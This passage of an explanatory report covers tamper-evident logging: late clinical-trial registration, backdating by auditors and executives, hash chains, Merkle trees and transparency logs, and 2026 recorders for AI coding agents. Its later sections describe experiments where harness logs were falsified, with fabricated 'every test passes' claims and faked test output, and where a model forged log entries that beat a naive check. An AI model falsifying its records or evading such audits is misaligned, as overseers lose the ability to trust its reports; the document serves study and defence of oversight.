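Together, the studies suggest that registration has a modest effect, and perhaps a larger one in big, closely supervised trials such as the NHLBI's. The fall from 57 to 8 per cent is too large to attribute to registration alone.

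### Plans registered after the trial began

Many investigators register their clinical trials late. Harriman and Patel (2016), in *When are clinical trials registered?*, found that only 33 of 108 trials published in one group of journals in 2013 had been registered on time. *Adherence to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors’ (ICMJE) prospective registration* found 99 late registrations in a sample of 439 registered trials. In 67 of those 99 trials, the investigators registered after they could have seen some of the primary outcome data. Only one of the 99 publications acknowledged the delay.

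Like a late entry in a log, a late trial registration is something readers can allow for if the investigators mark it as late. Blanco, Loder and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of non-prospective trial registration in clinical trials submitted to The BMJ*, followed 176 trials submitted to the journal between 2019 and 2021 without proper registration. Investigators had registered 146 of them late, by a median of 193 days. Of the 176 trials, 155 were eventually published, 96 of them in journals that claimed to follow the ICMJE's recommendations. Only 24 of the published articles disclosed the registration problem.

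From 2021 *The BMJ* also asked authors whether they had registered their trial prospectively. Of the 72 who answered and had registered late, 60 said they had registered prospectively. Blanco and colleagues suggest innocent reasons for this, such as mistaking ethical approval for registration, or following an American law that allows 21 days' grace. The journal accepted one trial that was registered late, after its authors explained that their first attempt to register had failed because of a wrong e-mail address. These figures come from trials that editors had already flagged, so they don't show how common late registration is among all submissions.

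Some trial entries are edited to make it look as though the trial was registered before it started. Holst and Carlisle (2024), in *Trials that turn from retrospectively registered to prospectively registered*, downloaded every saved version of 11,908 trial entries first registered in 2015. (Benjamin Carlisle is not the anaesthetist whose test for fabricated trials was described earlier.) In 235 entries, or 2.0 per cent, the start date originally fell before the registration date, and someone later moved it to a date after registration. Unlike backdating, which would make the commitment look earlier, these edits left the registration date unchanged and made the trial appear to start later.

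In 158 of the 235 entries, the change came after the trial had finished, when the investigators should have long known the date of their first patient. For the 113 trials with a published article, no article mentioned the change, and 12 stated that the trial had been registered prospectively. Holst and Carlisle could not establish intent, and some edits may have corrected real mistakes.

They caught the changes because ClinicalTrials.gov keeps every old version of an entry. A reader who opens only the current page sees a start date after the registration date and has no reason to suspect an edit. Blanco and colleagues guarded against the same edit by taking the enrolment date from the submitted manuscript instead of the register.

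Holst and Carlisle preregistered their own protocol, including a prediction that more than 5 per cent of entries would show the change. They found 2.0 per cent and reported that the prediction had failed. Blanco and colleagues acknowledge that they did not preregister theirs.

### Preregistration and sealed tests in AI evaluation

In machine learning, preregistration has so far been more of a trial than a requirement. Keita and Homan describe workshops, including one at the NeurIPS conference in 2020, where reviewers judged experimental plans before any results existed. They want conferences to keep preregistration as a supplement and also require a signed record of the run.

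A registered plan alone is weaker evidence in AI evaluation than in medicine. A heart trial takes years, and its investigators can't secretly run it once to see how it turns out, so a plan registered beforehand is fairly good evidence that they didn't know the result. An AI laboratory can run 200 tasks overnight, look at the scores and register its plan in the morning, so its plan is weak evidence unless someone else controlled access to the model or the tasks.

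In Gurram's comparison of simulated and real tools, the result depended on the equivalence margin chosen beforehand. The two passed as equivalent with a margin of 10 percentage points, but the same data would have failed with a margin of 5. The comparison for GPT-4.1 alone failed, but would have passed with a margin of 20. Giving an outsider a copy of the margin before the runs would let a reader rule out a later change without relying on the researcher's word.

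K-Veritas, software that Keita and Homan built to sign records of experiments, locks in some choices as the run proceeds. One public record from October 2026 covers a run of 2 hours and 23 minutes that trained a small language model on children's stories. The program printed its random seed, 1337, on the first line of output, and K-Veritas stored that line with a timestamp, so nobody could later claim that the run had used another seed. The record doesn't rule out earlier attempts with other seeds outside the software.

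In K-Veritas, an outside service signs a statement before an AI agent's session starts, listing which actions the log must include, such as file changes or messages. If the agent then deletes a file, its operator can't decide afterwards that deletions were never meant to be recorded. Like a trial's primary outcome, the list is set before anyone knows which answer would be convenient.

With a sealed test set, the evaluator makes the commitment instead of the developer. For example, an outside evaluator might write 200 new tasks and publish a commitment to them before the developer hands over the model. Because the commitment is hiding, the developer cannot train the model on the tasks. It is also binding, so the evaluator cannot replace tasks after seeing which ones the model failed, which matters if a competitor paid for the test.

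The evaluator can commit to each task separately, using a different random value for each, and later reveal only 20 of the 200. Readers can check those 20 against the published hashes, while the other 180 remain usable for the next model. This suits the cases in which ISED accepts secrecy, such as questions about weapons. If the evaluator chose the 20, it could pick the fairest ones, so a public lottery held after the commitment would be safer.

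The test tasks may stay secret only until the first run. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the evaluator has to send the tasks there, and the developer could keep them. The developer's next model may then have been trained on them, even though the hashes still match. To avoid this, the evaluator can run the model on machines that the developer can't read, or write new tasks for each model and commit to those.

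## Timestamps and tamper-evident logs

If the laboratory publishes a commitment to its test plan on Monday, a reader who opens it on Friday needs to know that it dates from Monday. The date inside the file doesn't help her much, because the writer or the writer's computer supplied it, so she needs a date from someone else.

### A five-minute window

Suppose an outside service receives the hash of a transcript at 14:05 and signs the hash together with the time. Nobody can compute the hash of a file that doesn't exist yet, so the transcript existed no later than 14:05. It may have existed for months by then. Brömme points out that an organisation doesn't necessarily deposit a hash at the time of the event the file describes.

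A writer can show that a file is no older than a certain time by including something nobody could have known earlier. Kidnappers photograph a hostage holding the day's newspaper for this reason. A computer can include a number from a public randomness beacon, a service that publishes a new random number at fixed intervals and keeps the old ones for anyone to look up.

The laboratory could combine the two:

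1. At 14:00 the beacon publishes a new number.
2. The harness copies the number into the first line of the transcript.
3. At 14:05 the outside service signs the hash of the finished file.

Anyone can check that the file took its final form between 14:00 and 14:05, but its contents may still be false. An employee who invented the transcript on Wednesday could paste in the number at 14:01 and send off the hash.

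The laboratory can make this harder by using the number to set part of the test, such as the figures in a calculation, so that answers invented on Wednesday won't match the questions. The employee could still get matching answers from a language model by 14:05. But if a real run takes half an hour, a complete transcript that depends on the 14:00 number and has a 14:05 timestamp can't be genuine.

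### Deloitte Canada and the computer clock

Auditors record their tests and conclusions in working papers, which the preparer and the reviewer each sign and date. Until November 2016, the software at Deloitte's Canadian firm let them choose the date. An update then took the date from the clock on the auditor's computer, and some auditors responded by changing the clock before they signed.

CPA Ontario's *Settlement Agreement* with the firm describes 930 instances of backdating in at least 39 audits. At least 35 members of CPA Ontario, the province's professional body for accountants, took part. Some were partners, and most of the backdating happened between November 2016 and March 2018.

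Staff at the firm's national office had foreseen the problem. They looked for a way to prevent or detect it and concluded there was none. They also decided not to tell auditors that changing the clock was forbidden, because they feared a warning would spread the idea. After a partner raised the issue in February 2018, the firm found a way to lock the date settings by early March. At least one partner still backdated sign-offs until May.

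Backdating often followed a quality check. According to the *Order* (2021) of Canada's audit regulator, CPAB, a team member would run a Deloitte program that found missing sign-offs and dates in the wrong order, such as a preparer's sign-off dated later than the reviewer's, and then tell colleagues to insert the missing sign-offs with earlier dates. Compliance Week quotes a similar finding by the US regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), that some auditors deleted and replaced sign-offs to put them in the right order. An inspector who checked only the order of the dates would have found nothing wrong with the altered files.

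The auditors told interviewers that they wanted the dates to reflect when they had done the work, but CPA Ontario's investigators found that in many cases they had not completed the work on the dates they chose. In more than half of the identified backdating, auditors signed off after the firm had issued its audit report but dated the sign-offs before it. They could have signed with the real date and added a note explaining when the work took place, but some said they had backdated to avoid the trouble of writing the note.

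The firm's investigators could not establish how far the backdating had spread. The computers' event logs went back six months at most and showed how long each clock had been wrong, in some cases up to two hours. If an auditor did hours of late work and then set the clock back just long enough to sign, the log would show only a brief change. The investigators found most of the backdating by searching e-mails, so they could easily have missed auditors who never wrote about it.

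CPA Ontario fined the firm C$900,000 and charged it C$695,000 in costs. The PCAOB imposed a penalty of US$350,000, and the Canadian regulator charged C$100,000 in costs. The firm had reported itself. It admitted breaches of professional rules to CPA Ontario but neither admitted nor denied the findings of the two regulators.

### Deadlines for closing an audit file

Auditing standards give auditors a fixed period after issuing the audit report to tidy and assemble the final file without recording each change. Under the Canadian standard, anyone who adds to or changes the file after that must record who made the change, when and why.

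Auditors in Canada ordinarily have no more than 60 days to assemble the final audit file, according to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *1171 Assembly of the Final Audit File*. The UK limit is also 60 days, according to ICAEW (2024), the professional body for accountants in England and Wales. In the United States, the PCAOB (2024) adopted a rule that cuts the limit from 45 days to 14. Bramwell explains in *New PCAOB Rules Would Push Auditors to Assemble Final Documentation More Quickly* that a shorter period leaves less opportunity for improper changes.

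A deadline doesn't stop someone willing to falsify the date. Canadian Accountant reports a PCAOB case in which an auditor named Mia signed off 339 papers in a 2019 file after the deadline. On Mia's instructions, members of the firm also backdated at least 30 papers by adding sign-offs in September and October 2020 that appeared to predate the audit report.

The deadline would be much harder to evade if the firm had to send the regulator a hash of the closed file on the last day. The regulator could then detect any later change without keeping a copy of the file. This check would have missed much of the Deloitte backdating, which took place while teams were still assembling their files.

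### Stock options before and after August 2002

A change in US reporting rules made it possible to see how much it matters that an outside party records a date early. An executive's stock option is a right to buy the company's shares at a fixed price, usually the market price on the grant date. If the share price is $30 on 3 March and $45 on 30 April, a board that grants options on 30 April but dates the papers 3 March gives the executive an immediate gain of $15 a share.

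By 2005 researchers had noticed that share prices tended to fall before the stated grant dates and rise right after them. Executives may have arranged their grants just ahead of good news, or companies may have chosen the dates later, when they could look back at the prices.

Until 29 August 2002, executives could often wait months to report a stock option grant. From then on, they had to report it to the US Securities and Exchange Commission within two business days. In 2007 the finance researchers Randall Heron and Erik Lie found that the stock price pattern around grants was much weaker after the change. The pattern disappeared for grants reported within a day but persisted for those reported later, and it tended to be stronger the longer the delay.

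Faster reporting should have made little difference if executives had just been good at predicting news. In a later paper, Heron and Lie estimated that companies had backdated or otherwise manipulated 23 per cent of unscheduled grants to top executives before the faster-reporting rule and 10 per cent after it.

The rule was part of a wider law passed after the Enron scandal, so executives had other reasons to be careful. That caution doesn't easily explain why the pattern grew with the reporting delay, but companies that report late may also be more careless or less honest in general.

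### Linked timestamps and RFC 3161 tokens

Executives reported each grant to a government agency. An AI agent may take thousands of actions in a run, so it needs a cheaper way to get outside dates. In 1991 the cryptographers Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta proposed a timestamping service that receives only the hash of a document and links each request to the one before:

1. A client sends the service a hash.
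2. The service issues a certificate with a serial number, the time, the client's hash and a hash of data from the previous certificate, and signs it.
3. When the next request arrives, the service tells the client who made it.

Suppose the client later bribes the service for a certificate dated last March. The service would have to insert it between two certificates that refer to each other and that other people already hold. A sceptical reader could ask those people for their copies and see that the new certificate doesn't fit. To succeed, the service would have to invent a long run of certificates with imaginary clients, or get many real clients to cooperate. Haber and Stornetta's company later printed a weekly hash in *The New York Times*, because nobody can replace the copies in every library.

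RFC 3161, an internet standard from 2001, describes a simpler kind of timestamp that is now common. The laboratory's software sends a file's hash to a timestamping authority, which returns a token, a signed statement containing the hash, the time and a serial number. To check the token, a reader computes the file's hash again, compares it with the one in the token and verifies the signature. The authority never sees the file, so the laboratory can timestamp secret test questions.

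The reader has to trust the timestamping authority's clock and its control of its signing key. Someone who stole the key could issue tokens for any date, and ordinary tokens aren't linked to others that might expose the forgery. The authority will also sign whatever hash it receives, so a laboratory could timestamp two versions of its scores and show only one.

### Hash chains

A hash chain applies the linking idea to the entries of a single log:

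h(i) = H(h(i−1) || e(i))

Here e(i) is entry *i*, h(i) is the hash stored beside it, and H and || mean the same as in the commitment formula. The chain starts from an agreed value, h(0). Each hash depends on its own entry and all the entries before it.

Suppose the laboratory's log has 160 entries, one for each task that ran, and an employee changes entry 57 from "fail" to "pass". A reader who recalculates the chain gets a different h(57) from the one in the log. Deleting entry 57 or swapping it with entry 58 also breaks the chain.

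But if the employee controls the whole file, he can repair the chain by recalculating the 104 hashes from h(57) to h(160), which takes a fraction of a second. He can also delete the last ten entries, since the first 150 form a valid chain on their own.

Rewriting the tail in this way can be detected if someone else holds a hash from after the altered entry. Suppose the laboratory had sent h(100) to an outside timestamping service at noon on Thursday. The recalculated h(100) would not match the deposited one, so the change to entry 57 would be detected. The employee could still rewrite entries 101 to 160 until the next deposit. The longer the time between deposits, the more of the log someone can rewrite undetected.

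### Merkle trees

Checking an entry against the latest hash in a chain requires all the later entries, or hashes of them. A Merkle tree makes the check much shorter.

With eight entries, the software hashes each entry, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair. That leaves four hashes, then two, then a single one called the root. To prove that entry 3 is in the tree, the laboratory supplies the entry and three hashes:

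- the hash of entry 4;
- the joint hash of entries 1 and 2;
- the joint hash of entries 5 to 8.

The reader hashes entry 3, combines the result with each of these hashes in turn, and compares the final hash with the root she already holds. If anyone had changed the entry, the two would not match.

Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to the proof. Proving membership among 1,024 (2¹⁰) entries takes 10 hashes, or 320 bytes at 32 bytes each. The laboratory can therefore deposit one root for a whole day of transcripts and later prove that a particular transcript was among them without handing over the rest.

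A tree kept entirely by the laboratory has the same weakness as a chain. The laboratory's staff can change an entry and calculate a new root, so to detect the change, a reader needs a copy of the original root that the laboratory doesn't control.

### Changing keys and protection from intruders

In the late 1990s the cryptographers Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey considered the threat of an intruder taking over the computer that writes the log. In their scheme, the computer starts with a secret key and gives a copy to a trusted machine elsewhere. It uses the key to compute a code for the first entry, then hashes the key to make the next key and erases the old one.

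An intruder who breaks in at entry 500 finds key 500, but he can't run the hash backwards to get key 499, so he can't create a valid code for an altered earlier entry. The trusted machine has a copy of the first key, so it can generate the rest and check the whole log. If the intruder cuts off the end of the log, the remaining codes will still be valid, so the trusted machine also needs to know roughly how many entries to expect.

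The intruder can write whatever he likes from entry 500 onwards. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) accept the same limit for their AI agent recorder. Changing keys would protect the earlier part of a transcript from an agent that breaks into the logging system during a run, but a laboratory that had kept a copy of the first key could still give a regulator a forged transcript.

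### Proving that a log only grew

In 2009 Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach designed a tree-shaped log for detecting tampering. If a regulator inspects the log on Monday and again on Friday, its operator can prove to her that it still contains everything she saw on Monday, without sending her the entries.

Suppose the log has 1,024 entries on Monday and 2,048 on Friday. Monday's root is the root of the left half of Friday's tree. The operator sends the regulator one hash, covering the 1,024 new entries. She joins it to Monday's root, hashes the pair and compares the result with Friday's root. If anyone had edited or removed one of the old entries, the two wouldn't match. For other sizes, the operator may have to send more hashes, but the number grows slowly with the size of the log.

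*Right to History* (2026), a proposal for logging AI agents' actions, cites Crosby and Wallach's 3-kilobyte proof for a log of 80 million events. With an ordinary hash chain, proving an entry in the middle would take about 40 million hashes, or more than a gigabyte.

Certificate Transparency put logs of this kind into everyday use. When someone visits a secure website, the browser checks a certificate from an organisation that vouches for the site's identity. A dishonest or hacked organisation can issue a false certificate, and the site's real owner may never find out. Certificate Transparency, specified in 2013, puts certificates in public logs that only grow, so site owners can look for certificates they didn't request.

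A log operator can still cheat by keeping two versions of the log. It might show a victim's browser a version that contains a false certificate and show everyone else a version without it. The operator only appends entries to each version, so every proof succeeds. People can detect the deception only by comparing the roots they have seen.

A witness is an outside party that remembers the last root it signed for a log. When the operator presents a new root, the witness signs it only after getting proof that the new log contains the old one. If there are five witnesses and readers accept a root only with three signatures, any two groups of three share at least one witness, so an operator can't get two conflicting versions accepted unless a witness signs both. If readers accepted two signatures, the operator could get each version signed by a different pair.

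Witnesses don't need to read the entries, so their signatures are no evidence that the entries are true.

### Which attack each mechanism exposes

| Mechanism | Editing or deleting an old entry | Rewriting or cutting off the tail | Showing readers different logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash chain kept by the operator | Yes, unless the operator recalculates the later hashes | No | No |
| Changing keys | Yes, if an intruder did it after breaking in | Rewriting of entries made before the break-in, yes; a cut only if the reader knows the expected length | No |
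| Hash or root with an outside timestamp | Yes, for entries before the latest deposit | Yes, back to the latest deposit | No, because the operator can timestamp both versions |
| Public tree log with witnesses | Yes, for entries under a witnessed root | Yes, back to the latest witnessed root | Yes, if too few witnesses collude |

The protections in the table work only if the reader checks the log against the outside copy. As Zhao notes, none of these mechanisms reveals events that the log never recorded.

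### Recorders for AI agents

In 2026 several developers used these components to build recorders for AI agents. *AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) describes a small program that uses a hash chain to record the steps of an AI-assisted task, such as the documents a model retrieved, its answer and a person's approval. In 2,000 trials, Nakrani altered, reordered, deleted or inserted entries, and the hash-chain check detected the tampering every time.

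That result is little evidence that the chain would expose a determined forger. The trials altered a finished log without recalculating the rest of the chain, and Nakrani acknowledges that someone who controls the file could recalculate it. Deleting the last entry also leaves a valid chain, so the 500 deletion trials presumably removed earlier entries.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the final entry explicitly. Their recorder adds a Merkle tree for every 100 events and deposits a hash built from the tree's root on a public blockchain. They tried four attacks at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events:

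| Attack | Hash chain only | With Merkle trees | With blockchain deposits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an event | 9 of 10 caught | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Delete an event | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Swap two events | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Present a second version of the log | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The hash chain did not detect changes to the last event because no later event contained its hash. The hash trees detected these changes, but an operator who also rebuilt the trees would have passed both local checks. Only the outside deposits exposed a second version of the log, because each version was internally consistent.

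Frequent deposits leave less of the log open to rewriting but cost more. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the computing work for each deposit on a test network and estimated the fees for 100,000 events, assuming one event a second:

| Events per deposit | Time open to rewriting | Fees on Ethereum | Fees on a cheaper network that settles on Ethereum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
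| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | $689 | $0.23 |

These figures depend on assumed currency prices and network fees, which can change quickly. The researchers prefer a blockchain when organisations in dispute have not agreed beforehand on whom to trust. For parties that already share an auditor, they think a timestamping authority or a transparency log may be cheaper and simpler. They did not test those alternatives against their own system.

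A blockchain gives records an independent date, but it can list them in a different order from the events they describe. Brömme points out that when several agents submit records at once, network delays and fees can put a later event ahead of an earlier one. He recommends that a separate component number the events before anyone submits them.

Recording itself adds little time to each event:

| Recorder | Time per event | Plain logging in the same test |
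|---|---|---|
| AuditWeave | 22 microseconds | 0.24 microseconds |
| Agent Flight Recorder | 48 microseconds (median) | 20 microseconds |
| Notarized Agents | About 450 microseconds of processor time (median) | Not given |

The Agent Flight Recorder's summary describes the 48 microseconds as added time, but the measurements show it is the total, so the recorder adds about 27 microseconds to plain logging. About one event in 100 takes much longer, around 30 milliseconds, because the software has to prepare and sign a deposit. The plain-logging figures aren't comparable either, since Nakrani's baseline only added items to a list in memory.

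*Notarized Agents* (2026) takes longer because the service that receives the agent's request encrypts and signs a receipt for it. A mail service, for example, would sign a receipt for each email the agent asked it to send. The agent's operator can't forge that signature, so the receipts are tamper-evident and also provide a second record of the agent's requests. The measurements used a mock log inside the same program, so they leave out the network delays that a real outside log would add.

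Nakrani notes that model calls usually take tens to hundreds of milliseconds. If one of the laboratory's half-hour tasks produced 1,000 events, even the receipts would need less than half a second of processor time.

Collecting records from many machines can be slow. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes a recorder that seals each agent run with a signature, an RFC 3161 timestamp and an entry in a Merkle log. In a test with 314 machines in ten regions, the collecting service lost no records, but its throughput stayed at about 62 requests a second as the load grew. The slowest 1 per cent of requests took about 27 seconds or more. A laboratory that timestamps records only on arrival would have to allow for that delay when interpreting the timestamps.

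Small mistakes in the software can also weaken the seal. In October 2026 Seyedkazemi Ardebili reported that, since that evaluation, the seal had been changed to cover file names as well as contents, and that a timestamp token now has to pass verification before it counts. Even with a correct seal, according to the evaluation, the person who holds the signing key can sign a false record, and no later check of the seal will detect it.

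## What an intact log can leave out

Suppose the laboratory had linked its log entries with a hash chain and deposited the final hash with an outside timestamping service on Thursday night, after the employee entered his 40 invented scores. On Friday, every check of the log would succeed because nobody had altered an entry since the deposit, even though 40 of the 200 entries were false when he wrote them. A log can also be incomplete from the start if its writer never enters something that happened.

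### Two histories with the same log

Zhao proves that a reader who has only the writer's own log can't confirm that the log is complete. In the proof, the reader checks a claim, such as "a person approved every email that the agent sent outside the firm in March", by applying a fixed rule to the records. The rule returns one of three verdicts: supported, contradicted or undecidable. It is sound if it never returns "supported" for a false claim or "contradicted" for a true one.

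1. Take a history in which the claim is true. The agent sent two emails in March, a person approved both, and the agent's log lists both.
2. Add a third email that nobody approved and that the agent left out of its log. The claim is now false, but the log hasn't changed.
3. The rule reads the same log with or without the third email, so it has to return the same verdict. "Supported" would be wrong if the agent sent that email, and "contradicted" would be wrong if it didn't. A sound rule can therefore only return "undecidable".

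An agent's log would be the same whether or not the agent also sent an unlogged email, so a sound rule that reads only the log can never return "supported" for the claim that the agent sent no such email. Signatures, hash chains and depositing the log's hash with an outsider don't help, because they all depend only on the log's entries, which are the same in both cases.

Contradicting the claim takes much less evidence. If the records show one email that the agent certainly sent, and a complete list of approvals doesn't include it, the claim is false whatever else happened in March.

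In Zhao's model, the agent and its operators may omit actions but never invent them. The argument also applies to invented entries. The laboratory's file of 200 scores would be identical if staff had run all 200 tasks and got those results, so a reader with only the file can't tell whether any scores were invented.

Soundness requires the verdict to be right in every possible history, whereas financial auditors aim for reasonable confidence and often test a sample.

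### Three emails in the log and four at the gateway

Zhao illustrates the proof with the firm whose agent logged three external emails while the mail gateway recorded four. The firm's statement that "a person approves every external email" is too vague to check, so Zhao first narrows it to emails with attachments sent outside the firm between 1 and 31 March 2026. Each of these emails must be covered by a grant, which is a permission that names the recipient and the attachment's hash. A signed-in person must have approved the grant before the agent sent the email.

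The agent writes its own log, an authorization server records the grants, and the firm's mail gateway records each delivery. Different teams run the server and the gateway.

| Email | What the records contain | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March | The agent's log names a grant. The server recorded a person's approval for the same recipient and file at 10:02:11, and the gateway delivered the email four seconds later. | Follows the policy |
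| 6 March | The agent's log has a confirmation from its chat window but names no grant. The server's log is complete and has no grant for this email. | Breaks the policy |
| Third email | The agent's log names no grant, and the firm lost the server's log for that hour while moving its storage. | Undecidable |
| Fourth email | The gateway delivered it from the agent's account. The agent's log has no entry, and the server has no matching grant. | Undecidable |

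The agent's log passes its signature and hash-chain checks even though it omits the fourth email, so an auditor learns of that email only from the gateway. Door-card records can similarly reveal a visit missing from an operator's log. If the gateway also recorded which program sent each email, an auditor could tell who sent such an email in future.

Only the 6 March email contradicts the firm's claim. Someone may have clicked "confirm" in the chat window, but the agent's own interface recorded the click, so the entry shows only that the agent reported an approval. The auditor could have the same entry even if nobody had clicked. Zhao's proof therefore applies to approvals as well as to actions.

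The case is invented, and Zhao hasn't tested the method on real records.

### 28 false records with valid hash chains

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the software that runs an agent writes a false log. They used five harnesses for AI coding agents: aider, cline, opencode, SWE-agent and mini-swe-agent. They gave each harness 14 programming tasks, with at most seven minutes per task. Eight tasks were rebuilt from failures in working software, and six came from a public benchmark.

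For the main test, the researchers modified aider to falsify its record during the run. In 14 runs it left out the model's first reply. In another 14 it added a paragraph the model had never written, claiming that the agent had re-run the whole test suite and that "every test passes". The researchers also had aider compute a hash chain over its record. The chain verified in all 28 runs because aider had computed it over the falsified record.

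A second log, kept outside the harness, exposed all 28. One program, placed between the harness and the model, recorded every request and reply, and another recorded each process start and file change. Checking the outside log and the harness's record for content missing from the other revealed the omitted replies and the added paragraphs. The same check flagged none of 28 honest aider records.

This is strong evidence that a seal doesn't detect false writing, though the result follows almost by definition. The more uncertain question is whether the outside log works on records that the researchers haven't falsified themselves in a known way. They tried it on records from other models, where a script had removed, changed or added one item in each:

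| Test | Altered records detected | Honest records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| aider made to write falsely | 28 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| Five harnesses, a second company's model | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115 |
| Three harnesses, a third company's model | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |

The single false alarm in the middle row makes the method look better than it is. Harnesses legitimately write some text that never passes through the model, so the comparison needs a list of exceptions, and the researchers extended that list after seeing these records. With only the exceptions they had named beforehand, the comparison would have flagged 37 of the 115 honest records. The last row is the best evidence of how the method would work for an auditor, because the researchers committed to every rule before the first run.

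The researchers also gave a language model the rules and asked it to add a false entry that would pass. All 65 attempts with new text failed, but all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the record succeeded, because the original rule checked only whether a sentence had appeared in the outside log, not how often. After they changed one line, the rule caught all 50 attempts in a second round, though it also wrongly flagged 2 of 21 honest cline records.

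### Omissions that nobody intended

The comparison also uncovered a fault that the researchers hadn't planted. SWE-agent accepts one tool call per reply. If a model sends three, SWE-agent rejects the reply and asks for one, but saves neither the reply nor the rejection. In the 28 runs with the third company's model, 37 of the 412 tool calls were missing from the saved records, spread over 19 runs. Each record still looked complete, and every entry in it was true.

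Among 365 unaltered records, the researchers found 33 that would mislead a reader, nearly all from SWE-agent. An inspector who finds a gap therefore can't assume that anyone meant to hide something.

Careful reading is a poor substitute for the outside log. Dai and colleagues showed altered and unaltered records to three language models and a panel of 20 people. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49 per cent of the altered records and 5 per cent of the unaltered ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 85 per cent of the altered records but also 42 per cent of the unaltered ones. The panel, by majority vote, flagged 37 per cent of the altered records and 10 per cent of the unaltered ones.

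Missing replies were even harder to detect. When the researchers asked the models directly whether a record was faithful, Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply and 5 of 13 honest ones, a small difference. DeepSeek V4 Pro flagged 8 of the 14 records with a missing reply and 11 of 14 honest ones.

Few developers offer anything better than the harness's own record. The researchers had language models from two companies search the source code of 16 agent frameworks for a log that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Neither model found one.

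### What an outside log misses

An outside log of messages shows what the model wrote, which may be false. If the model itself falsely claims that all the tests passed, the claim will be in both logs and comparing them won't reveal the error. A checker still has to compare the claim with the tool outputs.

A harness could also give the model false results. In 14 further runs, Dai and colleagues modified mini-swe-agent to replace a failed test's output with a passing one before the model saw it. The false result then also appeared in the outside log of messages. The other recorder still exposed the change because it took the exit code, a number that is zero when a program succeeds, directly from the test program. In the 11 runs where a test had failed, the exit code was nonzero despite the reported pass.

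The operator is harder to guard against, because a laboratory that runs both recorders can rewrite both logs. The company that supplies the model may keep its own copy of each request. In one set of runs, Dai and colleagues retrieved all 708 copies and found them identical to their log. For later runs of cline and opencode, the company returned copies of only about three-quarters of the calls. A laboratory that tests its own model on its own machines has no outside supplier to keep copies.

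### Receipts from the services an agent calls

Whoever receives an agent's request can also record it. In Sello, the protocol proposed in *Notarized Agents*, every service signs a receipt for what it did:

1. The agent shows the service an authorization token, a signed pass issued for the agent's use. The token contains a public key belonging to the agent's owner, the person or firm on whose behalf it acts.
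2. The service does what the agent asked, or refuses. It writes a receipt with the type of action, the outcome, the time, and hashes of the request and the response.
3. The service encrypts the receipt with the owner's public key, signs it with its own key, and submits it to a public log.
4. The owner searches the log for the hash of the token, checks the signatures and decrypts the receipts.

The agent can't substitute a different encryption key, because doing so would invalidate the signature on the token.

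Sello might settle the case of the fourth email. If the mail service had signed a receipt, it would refer to the token that the sender presented, so the auditor could distinguish the agent from a person who had logged in to the same account. (She would still have to consider whether someone had borrowed the token.)

An agent that deletes files on its own computer, or calls a service that doesn't take part, leaves no receipt. The proposal suggests that some services could issue a heartbeat receipt every few seconds, so that a gap would look suspicious, but this hasn't been built. A service could also collude with the agent's operator and sign a receipt for something that never happened.

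The owner may not receive every receipt either. If the public log holds twenty and its operator returns only ten, those ten will still pass their checks, which don't detect the missing receipts. She can avoid this by downloading the whole log or by having services submit receipts to several logs.

The largest obstacle is that services have no reason to take part. According to the proposal, dated May 2026, adoption is zero and is expected to grow only if a law requires receipts, payment depends on them, or customers will pay more for them.

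### No entry, no action

A system can require a log entry before it acts, instead of relying on a search for missing entries afterwards. A hospital medicine cabinet can work this way, unlocking only after a nurse enters her name and the patient's.

Keita and Homan apply the idea to AI agents in K-Veritas, which fixes, before a session starts, the list of actions that the log must include. The log is complete if no listed action can take effect before the software has committed the entry for that action. K-Veritas makes the entry at the point where the agent calls its tools. Instructing the agent to log its own actions wouldn't be enough, because a faulty agent or a dishonest operator could act and skip the entry.

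Each entry links the agent that acted, the inputs and outputs, and the action's position in the session. If one agent starts others, the entries also show which agent started which, so an operator can't later blame one agent for another's action without breaking the record.

The guarantee holds only if there is no way to act without going through the log. Dai and colleagues closed off one such route by confining the harness so that it could connect to the outside only through the logging program, and no other connection succeeded in 84 runs. Zhao suggests having the mail gateway check for a grant before it delivers an email, which would have stopped the 6 March email.

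An entry made before the action can also be false. If the computer crashes after logging "send email" but before sending it, the log records an email that was never sent. The software needs to log the outcome afterwards so that a reader can recognise an action that started but didn't finish.

### Why checklists and authors' logs fail Keita and Homan's test

Keita and Homan want computer science conferences to require what they call experiment nonrepudiation: a tamper-evident record must bind the reported numbers to a specific computation that ran, and the author must be unable to alter or deny the record afterwards. Any system that provides this needs six properties:

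- **Passivity:** the observing software doesn't change the computation.
- **Data blindness:** it never reads the author's data.
- **Execution-binding:** it links the reported numbers to a particular run, with computer activity that fits the claim.
- **Tamper-evidence:** a change to any part of the record invalidates the signature.
- **Author-key separation:** someone with no stake in the paper holds the signing key.
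- **Independent verifiability:** anyone can check the record with a public key.

Conference checklists lack most of these. NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, introduced one in 2021 that asks authors whether they disclosed details such as training settings and computing resources. An author who invented the results can answer "yes" to every question. In 2024, NeurIPS tested a language model that compared authors' answers with their papers. This check helps authors who forgot to report error bars, but it can't show whether the error bars came from real runs.

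Some conferences also ask volunteers to check that a paper's code works, but this doesn't show that the code produced the paper's results. Few papers have code that passes even this check. According to Keita and Homan, a study of nearly 750 machine learning papers at security conferences found that 40 per cent came with code or other materials, and 44 per cent of those ran successfully. Setting up committees to check the materials made no significant difference.

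Many researchers log their experiments with commercial tools such as Weights & Biases, but they choose what to record, can edit the logs, and decide which runs to share.

### Counting every run

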